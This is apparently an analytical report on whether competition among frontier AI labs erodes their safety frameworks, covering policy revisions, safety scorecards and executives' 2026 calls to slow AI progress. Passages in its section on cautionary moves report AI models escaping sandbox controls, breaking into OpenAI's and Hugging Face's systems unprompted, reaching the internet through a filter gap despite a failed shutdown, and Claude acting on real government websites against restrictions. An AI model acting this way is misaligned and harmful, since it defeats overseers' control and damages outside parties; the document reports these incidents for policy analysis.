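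The same episode shows competition limiting what outsiders can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would withhold such information whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to win one.

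### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic over version 3.0. These critics complain that Anthropic let everyone believe the pause was binding, when the footnote had always made it conditional. Others hold that the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, in which case the change broke it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

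Anthropic changed the rule before reaching the levels where the pause would have been hardest to avoid, so it isn't clear that the company ever released a model that violated the policy in force at the time. But such a promise is valuable mainly because people expect it to hold when it becomes hard to keep, so a company that withdraws it shortly before then gives up most of that value, even though it has followed the policy as written.

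Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protections. Their objections are mostly about accountability, since Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for safety work.

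Anthropic has met some of its new goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside hackers in Anthropic's reward program combined. This is an improvement, though Anthropic had said in advance that it could probably achieve the goal.

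### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including all five labs, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Meta published its first framework on February 3, 2025, Google published a revised one on February 4, and xAI released a draft that month. Because the labs had agreed on a deadline, the close timing doesn't show that they were racing one another.

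Google's version also has a competitor clause. Google wrote that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's commitment has a similar effect. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise would not apply if a competitor already sold an equally dangerous model.

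The frameworks haven't converged on everything. In September 2025 Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion.

xAI said it would publish a final framework within three months of its draft. It missed that date in May 2025 and published in August. Labs have also released models before the reports on their safety tests were ready, as in some of these cases from 2025.

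| Lab and model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24 | February 24 | None |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 22 | May 22 | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

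Google's explanation was that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental, and OpenAI's was that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, but the labs' behavior in them doesn't divide neatly by legal form. The lab with a trust was on time, while the lab under a nonprofit did about as well as Google.

### Why a clause is better evidence than a date

When labs change their commitments at about the same time, the dates fit rivalry and a shared cause about equally well. A competitor clause is more informative because it describes what the lab would do under different circumstances, which dates can't show. OpenAI has in effect written that its safeguards might be weaker if a rival's were weaker. In the equation adapted from Manski, this amounts to saying that *b*, the reaction to rivals' conduct, is greater than zero. A lab responding only to new technology or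 government demand would have little reason to mention rivals.

How strongly such a clause suggests pressure from rivals depends on how often a lab would write one anyway, since any company likes to have a way out of an expensive promise. Suppose a lab under pressure has a 60% chance of writing one and a lab that feels no pressure has a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing the clause moves the odds that the lab is under pressure from even to 3 to 1.

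The labs borrow from one another, so it would be wrong to multiply by 3 again for each lab. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta for some of its criteria and notes that its new reports parallel Anthropic's. Some of the clauses may be copies, and a copied clause is weaker evidence about the lab that copied it.

None of this shows that a lab has weakened its safety commitments because its rivals did. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. The next big revision to become public was OpenAI's, six months later, and OpenAI had a different reason for it.

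### Moves toward caution

| Date | Lab | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | It could no longer rule out that the model would help make biological weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards for High biological capability in ChatGPT agent | The same doubt about its own model |
| Early August 2026 | OpenAI | Pause in some work on its Astra model | It couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability |
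| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI | Rewrite of its framework; two-week pause in some training | A break-in by its own models |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Astra's strongest hacking abilities for selected testers only | Astra met the Critical threshold |
| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Pause in training and testing its most capable models | A model reached the internet |
| October 9, 2026 | Anthropic | No live internet in internal evaluations | Claude had acted on real websites |
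| October 23, 2026 | OpenAI | No internet in frontier training | A series of incidents |
| October 23, 2026 | Moonshot | Release of a model trained without cyberattack material | Concern about misuse |

The biological safeguards rely mainly on classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic judged its models dangerous enough to need these safeguards because the models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It couldn't prove that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial left the question open. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, before any rival had done so and about eight weeks before OpenAI did.

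The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

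OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra by August 8, according to *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (iClarified, 2026). *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) described a wider slowdown later that month. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power to build better models.

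This was the first real test of OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did stop some of the work. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The same post set out safeguards for that level. Ina Fried's Axios article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release the model broadly but reserve its full abilities for a small group. So the promise changed how OpenAI released the model but delayed it only a little.

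The September pause was broader. A research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filter on web address lookups and reached the internet. OpenAI's emergency shutdown then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the company can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposed a stricter rule than anything the company had promised in April 2025. It argued that labs should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

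Anthropic's problem was similar but milder. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions and taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Two weeks later, OpenAI ended internet access for frontier training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI could have been following Anthropic, but it had plenty of reasons of its own.

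Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Reducing the model's hacking skill was one of the few precautions available, because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and a company can't recall a downloaded model or monitor its use.

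### Capability, incidents and state laws

Rising capability explains the biological safeguards of 2025 well. Within two months of each other, two labs with different structures came to have the same doubt about their models, and both had frameworks that set out how to respond. Rising capability probably also explains the restricted releases of hacking models in 2026. A common cause can push labs toward caution as well as toward military sales.

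The escape, not capability alone, explains why OpenAI stopped training on September 20 rather than a month earlier or later. Incidents also give a company selfish reasons to be careful, because a model that breaks into its developer's systems is a problem whatever the developer thinks about humanity's future. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies slow down to protect their profits.

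New state laws are a weaker explanation for these steps. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

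All three laws came too late to explain the biological safeguards of 2025, since California's governor didn't sign the first, SB 53, until that September. They mainly regulate documents, and none of them orders a lab to pause training, disconnect it from the internet or keep a hacking model away from the public. They are also an unlikely reason for a Chinese company to retrain a model.

California's law requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, so a delay like the one with Grok 4's report could now be illegal. The law applies equally to a public benefit corporation and a division of Google. Labs will therefore keep producing similar frameworks and reports even if they stop watching each other, so that similarity won't be evidence of imitation.

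The same law may also encourage labs to promise less. It requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the state could enforce any promise to pause that they contain. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect less than two months after the law did. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, so the law is a less likely reason for dropping the promise to pause than the reasons the company gave.

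### What is left of the claim about competition

Labs sometimes accept a disadvantage that their rivals don't. OpenAI stopped training its best models for eleven days while competing with other labs, and Moonshot made its model less capable in at least one area. But these decisions don't show that legal structure made the difference. Moonshot has no trust or nonprofit parent, and Google also restricted a hacking model. OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee with a veto, but there is no public sign that the nonprofit ordered either of the company's pauses.

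Labs have mostly weakened promises about future dangers and strengthened protections against dangers they could already see. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause commitment for models it hadn't built yet but kept the filters on its existing ones. Competition should have the most influence on promises about future dangers, because falling behind is easier to picture than a disaster. OpenAI doesn't fully fit this pattern, since it shortened its tests for models it was about to release.

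Nobody has yet seen what a lab does when caution would mean losing the lead. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks at most, and it released a new flagship within seven weeks of the second pause. Anthropic's appendix would require a longer delay only if the company were clearly ahead or all its close rivals were careful too. Neither condition obviously holds, even after leaders at several labs publicly called in September for the industry to slow down.

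## Scored comparisons of the labs

Several groups of researchers have given the labs numerical scores for safety or openness. On the AI Safety Index, the gap between the highest and lowest of the five labs grew from 1.48 points in 2024 to 2.01 in 2026, on a scale that ends at 4.3, which suggests the labs are not converging. The two labs with unusual legal forms score well, but Google isn't far behind them. The scores are also a better measure of what labs publish than of what they do.

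Labs can get worse without becoming more alike. If two labs score 60 and 40 and each loses 20 points, they are still 20 points apart. In a race to the bottom, where careful labs copy careless ones, the average score would fall and the gap would shrink.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies. The Institute has since added more in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

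For the newest edition, the Institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains closest to their own work. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them within each domain and then across the six.

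| Company | Legal form | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Controlled by a nonprofit | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Listed company | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Ordinary company, part of SpaceX from 2026 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
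| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | For-profit company | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit company | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | For-profit company | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Five labs, average | | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| Five labs, highest minus lowest | | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 2.01 |
| Five labs, standard deviation | | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

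The last three rows cover only the five labs that appear in every edition, because adding a low scorer such as Mistral would widen the gap even if no company had changed. The standard deviation, which measures how far the labs typically are from their average, rose with each edition. The average was also higher in 2026 than in 2024, so judging by these scores, the labs improved overall while their scores spread out.

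xAI accounts for much of this. Without it, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring labs narrowed slightly, from 1.48 in 2024 to 1.34 in 2026. xAI's score fell in 2026 mainly because of lower grades for governance and information sharing. It had also stopped answering the Institute's survey. Nearly half of the survey is about whistleblowing policies, which fall under governance, and answering it is itself one of the information-sharing indicators. So xAI may have become less careful, less cooperative with the Institute, or both.

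Anthropic and OpenAI did become more alike. The gap between them fell from 0.81 points to 0.38 because OpenAI's score rose faster than Anthropic's.

The results also depend on which companies are compared. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the Institute's announcement of the December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) wrote that the top performers had widened the gap. They had pulled further ahead of Meta and xAI, but across the seven companies in both 2025 editions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 2.27 to 1.65 because DeepSeek had improved so much. The Institute's full report, *AI Safety Index* (2025), suggested that lower-ranked companies might catch up further by the next edition, but in that edition the gap among those seven rose back to 2.19.

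Converting the letter grades to numbers gives the gap between the five labs in each domain.

| Domain | Gap in December 2024 | Gap in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Current harms | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Existential safety | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The gap in grades narrowed only in risk assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all have a C+. In existential safety, xAI and Meta had an F both times, so their grades could not drop any lower.

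The grades for safety frameworks seem inconsistent with the graders' comments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the graders criticized all the leading labs for weakening their promises to pause, with one of them writing that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet in the 2026 edition, Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Apparently, a lab can raise its grade by writing a more detailed framework, even if the framework promises less.

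The overall scores don't show a general retreat either. The five-lab average fell between December 2025 and July 2026, but only because of xAI. The average of the other four rose slightly, from 2.04 to 2.07.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the sources of training data, the results of risk tests and the number of users.

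The researchers' methods have changed with each edition. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, which could include information that hadn't been public. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) received reports from seven companies and compiled the other six themselves, including those for Anthropic and xAI.

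| Lab | Legal form | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | Controlled by a nonprofit | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | Listed company | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | Listed company | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Ordinary company | – | – | 14 |
| First four, average | | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| First four, highest minus lowest | | 18 | 13 | 15 |

From 2024 to 2025, the average score of the four labs included in every edition fell by 13.5 points. All four disclosed less of what the researchers asked for, but they didn't become more alike, as the gap between their scores grew by 2 points. Over the whole period the gap shrank by 3 points, but Meta fell from first of the four to last and Anthropic rose from last to first.

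The average score across all companies rose from 37 to 58, then fell to 41. Wan and colleagues read the fall as lost progress, but they had also made the test harder. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and adapted the rest from old ones. Before 2025, a company could earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

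Some of the decline is real. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5. The Israeli company AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training.

The clearest sign of convergence in these scorecards appears when Amazon is added. Amazon scored 12 in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, so the gap among the five companies shrank from 42 points to 19 and then 15. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Wan and colleagues suggest that its members want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. That shared incentive could move them toward the middle even if none of them feared losing customers to the others. But most of the narrowing happened between 2023 and 2024, when the researchers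 started accepting companies' own reports, so the new method may explain some of it.

Whether a company sells mainly to other businesses predicts its transparency score better than its legal form does. The four that do, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged 68 points in 2025, while the other nine averaged 29. The gap is largest for the data, labor and computing that go into a model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to businesses earned about five times as many points in this area as the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points available. Copyright lawsuits give all of them a reason not to disclose their training data, whatever their legal form.

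Companies can also raise their scores by responding to the researchers. In 2025 each company had a week to first reply to its provisional score. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators and gained nearly 10 points, which is a large gain compared with the 15-point gap among the four labs.

Ten of the companies that Wan and colleagues approached didn't take part and weren't scored. One said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of openness didn't suit a company serving businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

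### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas including testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scores companies only on what they had published themselves by the end of 2024, and gives no credit where the researchers found no evidence.

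| Company | Legal form | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Controlled by a nonprofit | 83% |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 80% |
| Google | Listed company | 77% |
| Microsoft | Listed company | 73% |
| Meta | Listed company | 67% |
| Amazon | Listed company | 67% |
| Inflection AI | PBC | 37% |
| Apple | Listed company | 13% |

The study covers a single date, so it can't show whether the companies were converging. Only one indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and one separates Anthropic from Google. These gaps are too small to mean much, because the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 decisions, or about seven per company. The gap is much larger between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%.

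A company could also earn points without doing anything. For the commitment on watermarking AI-made images and sound, Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies whose models produced neither.

Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of some companies' published self-assessments. Meta counted its public documents as fulfilling its promise to share information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but didn't specify that these covered its AI systems.

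### Whether the same legal form brings similar scores

Nobody scored xAI while it was a benefit corporation, a status it gave up seven months before the first Safety Index. The Transparency Index didn't include xAI until 2025, and the company didn't sign the White House commitments.

The closest substitute is the Safety Index of July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute was still telling its graders that xAI was a benefit corporation. Scores for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spanned 1.41 points, nearly as much as the 1.58 points across all five labs. By December, the Institute had told the graders that xAI had dropped the status, and xAI's score fell by only 0.06, so the label seems to have had little effect on the graders.

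Anthropic and OpenAI are a better pair to compare. In December 2024, Google's score was between theirs. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places, but OpenAI's score was closer to Google's than to Anthropic's. Scores also varied widely among the ordinary companies, with Google's about three times xAI's.

On the Transparency Index, Anthropic and OpenAI disclose many of the same things. In 2025 they had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI didn't, and OpenAI earned two that Anthropic didn't. Amazon and Google also matched each other closely. These similarities might reflect the companies' legal forms, but other things they have in common could explain them just as well. Anthropic and OpenAI are young companies that share former colleagues, and Amazon and Google are giants with large cloud businesses.

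A PBC charter guarantees little about how a lab behaves. Inflection AI and Anthropic are both PBCs, but Inflection scored less than half as much as Anthropic on the White House commitments. Inflection may have published so little because Microsoft had hired most of its staff by then.

Five labs are also too few for a statistical test. If legal form had no effect and every ranking were equally likely, Anthropic and OpenAI would still take the top two places one time in ten. Even that result, the strongest possible, would miss the usual standard of one in twenty. Including all nine companies from the 2026 edition lowers the figure to one in 36, but it also brings in companies from China and France, which differ from the two American start-ups in many ways besides legal form.

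### How much of the score comes from structure itself

One of the Safety Index's indicators covers company structure and gives credit for enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, so a lab with a trust gets part of its score simply for having one.

That part is probably small. The structure indicator is one of four in the governance domain, which is one of six. If the graders weighted all four equally, the difference between an F and an A+ for structure would change the total by

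4.3 ÷ (4 × 6) = 0.18 points.

This could explain two-thirds of OpenAI's lead over Google in July 2026, but only about a quarter of Anthropic's.

Graders choose their own weights, so leaving out the governance domain is a stricter check. Averaging the other five letter grades doesn't change the order, with Anthropic at 2.46, OpenAI at 2.12, Google DeepMind at 2.00, Meta at 1.00 and xAI at 0.54. Some bias could remain, because a grader who admires a lab's structure may judge its other work more kindly.

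### Documents and conduct

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. On whistleblowing, the graders thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it. They also found that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records didn't match their policies. The Institute could see these differences because the disputes had become public, but most disputes inside a company never become public.

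Scoring conduct directly can be uneven too. In 2026 the Institute added an indicator on military use, but graders explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although the other four labs also do military work. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the graders disagreed. The other two scorecards aren't fully independent, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

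The Institute's reviewers and its president have explained the low scores differently. In 2024 the reviewers thought companies couldn't resist the profit motive without independent oversight, though they called Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's original one promising. Max Tegmark, the president, blamed the low grades of December 2025 on a lack of regulation, as Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. Either explanation could account for low scores across the industry, but not for Anthropic scoring four times as high as xAI, which operates in the same market and under much the same laws.

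Wan and colleagues think the differences in openness mostly reflect how much each company cares about it. If so, competition leaves the labs considerable freedom over what they disclose. They may have less freedom over decisions that would delay a product by months, which publishing a document rarely does.

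## What the people inside the labs say drove them

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported slowing AI progress, though some promised much more than others. Many lab employees had already said that competition was the obstacle to slowing down. These statements are good evidence that people inside the labs feel pressure from rivals now. They are weaker evidence that people felt it in 2024 and 2025, because Dario Amodei, who made the first and fullest of the four leaders' statements, came to want a slowdown only in the months before he wrote it.

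### Four executives in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on September 12 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He added that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make AI's risks worse.

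By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with the government's help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

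Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, reprints Altman's reply, and Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quotes Musk's. For Hassabis, the table relies on a summary by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

| Executive | Position | Commitment | Obstacles named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the pace of improvement | Evaluators with employee-like access | Commercial incentives, the law, authoritarian states |
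| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | The same | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is right | None reported | Details still to work out |

Giving evaluators access doesn't by itself slow a lab down. The second step would, and nobody offered to take it alone. Fear of rivals would lead a lab to promise only things that don't slow it down, but so would wanting credit for caution without slowing down.

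Altman agreed within hours, probably because he was responding to the same incident as Amodei rather than following him. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, which makes sense because the break-in had started there.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei also thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Competition from China puts pressure on all five American labs at once, so in a comparison of those five it works like a common cause, not the kind of competition that competitive override requires.

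Amodei's comments about the past are more relevant to the parallel moves of 2024 and 2025. He wrote that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He said he became convinced of the need to slow down only "over the last few months". If so, he had no wish to slow down in 2024 for competition to override. Competition could still have weakened smaller precautions, for example by shortening safety tests.

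Supporting a slowdown soon became politically risky. Grech recounts that President Trump, who had already said a slowdown would help China, called the idea a "sick conspiracy" on September 14. Three days later, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had endorsed. Altman returned to the subject in November. By then, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the White House had itself backed steps like embedded evaluators.

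### What employees said

The idea of slowing down predates Amodei's essay. In 2023, as Grech notes, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause, and he founded xAI the same year. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace the whole frontier. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed. Stephanie Chan, another signatory, commented that Hassabis and many other AI leaders had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

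So people at a lab under a nonprofit, a lab with a trust and two ordinary listed companies accepted the same description of their situation. That is some evidence for competitive override, but the 1,171 signatures aren't independent, because everyone signed the same text and many of the signers know each other. They also had a motive to sign, since the description excuses their own work. John Schulman, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and is now at the start-up Thinking Machines, commented that he would like labs to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. He evidently thinks competition leaves them room to do at least that.

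Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in early September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He made the same complaint about both labs, although one was under a nonprofit and the other had a trust. He also gave up a job at a company that was about to go public, so he had less reason than an executive to flatter it. Still, people who are content with a lab's caution don't resign over it, so resignation letters are bound to sound alarmed.

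Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, stayed. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. No company would want an employee to say this shortly before a share sale, so it is easier to believe he meant it. But his statement is about the danger and doesn't explain why Anthropic carries on.

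### OpenAI and Anthropic on limits to capability

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than Altman had in September by proposing that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only by showing that its safeguards were adequate. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

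Pachocki suggested defining the limit in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for guessing among four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

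Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models.

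Two competitors were discussing a limit that would apply to both, as we'd expect if each were willing to slow down provided the other did. Kaplan also disclosed figures that a company concerned only with its lead would probably have kept private. But while they argue over how to measure the limit, both labs can support limits in general without accepting any particular one. A lab might even prefer a measure because its rivals would hit the limit first, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

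### Frimpong's study of four companies

Executives choose what to reveal, so an outsider's comparison of companies by a common method would help. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) attempts one for Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has a formal ethics or safety process that has little effect on decisions. Unlike "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, the principles in Frimpong's account may be sincere, but the people responsible for them can't stop a launch.

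Frimpong read company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic papers, and sorted the evidence under five headings:

- what ethics structures the company had
- whether they could change a decision
- how much competitive pressure the company was under
- whether staff could get a concern heard or a product delayed
- what became of the oversight in the end

He concludes that oversight lost authority to competitive pressure at all four companies. At Google, he points to the dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and to responsibility scattered across engineering, legal, policy and product teams. At OpenAI, he cites the departure of safety researchers and the crisis of November 2023. He finds that Meta's overseers often reacted to products already released. Microsoft had a well-established review process but still faced pressure to add AI to its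 products quickly.

The four companies look alike partly because of how he chose them. To be included in the study, a company had to face substantial competition and have a documented controversy over ethics or governance. This excludes companies that faced competition without such a controversy, and companies whose oversight failed without competition, so nobody can tell from the remaining cases whether competition made the difference. Geddes raised the same objection to Skocpol's choice of revolutions.

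Some of the dates also fit poorly with the race Frimpong describes. Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell two months later, well before ChatGPT set off that race. Frimpong acknowledges that Meta's troubles with misinformation and content moderation also predate generative AI. If ethics staff had little authority before the race, the structures may have been weak from the start.

Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet he treats the company as further support for the theory because it faced the same pressures. Open conflict is not much of a test of the theory if its presence and absence both count as support.

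Frimpong also acknowledges that he did all the coding himself, interviewed nobody and saw no internal records. He describes the design as suited to exploring how organizations work rather than to establishing causes. His evidence also overlaps with the Harvard Law Review's chapter on amoral drift, which he cites. The study does support the narrower conclusion that having an ethics process doesn't guarantee that the process has any power. Testing the rest of his argument would take a record of how often each company's safety staff delayed a launch, and whether they did so less often after a rival's release.

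### Whether the labs would slow down if they could

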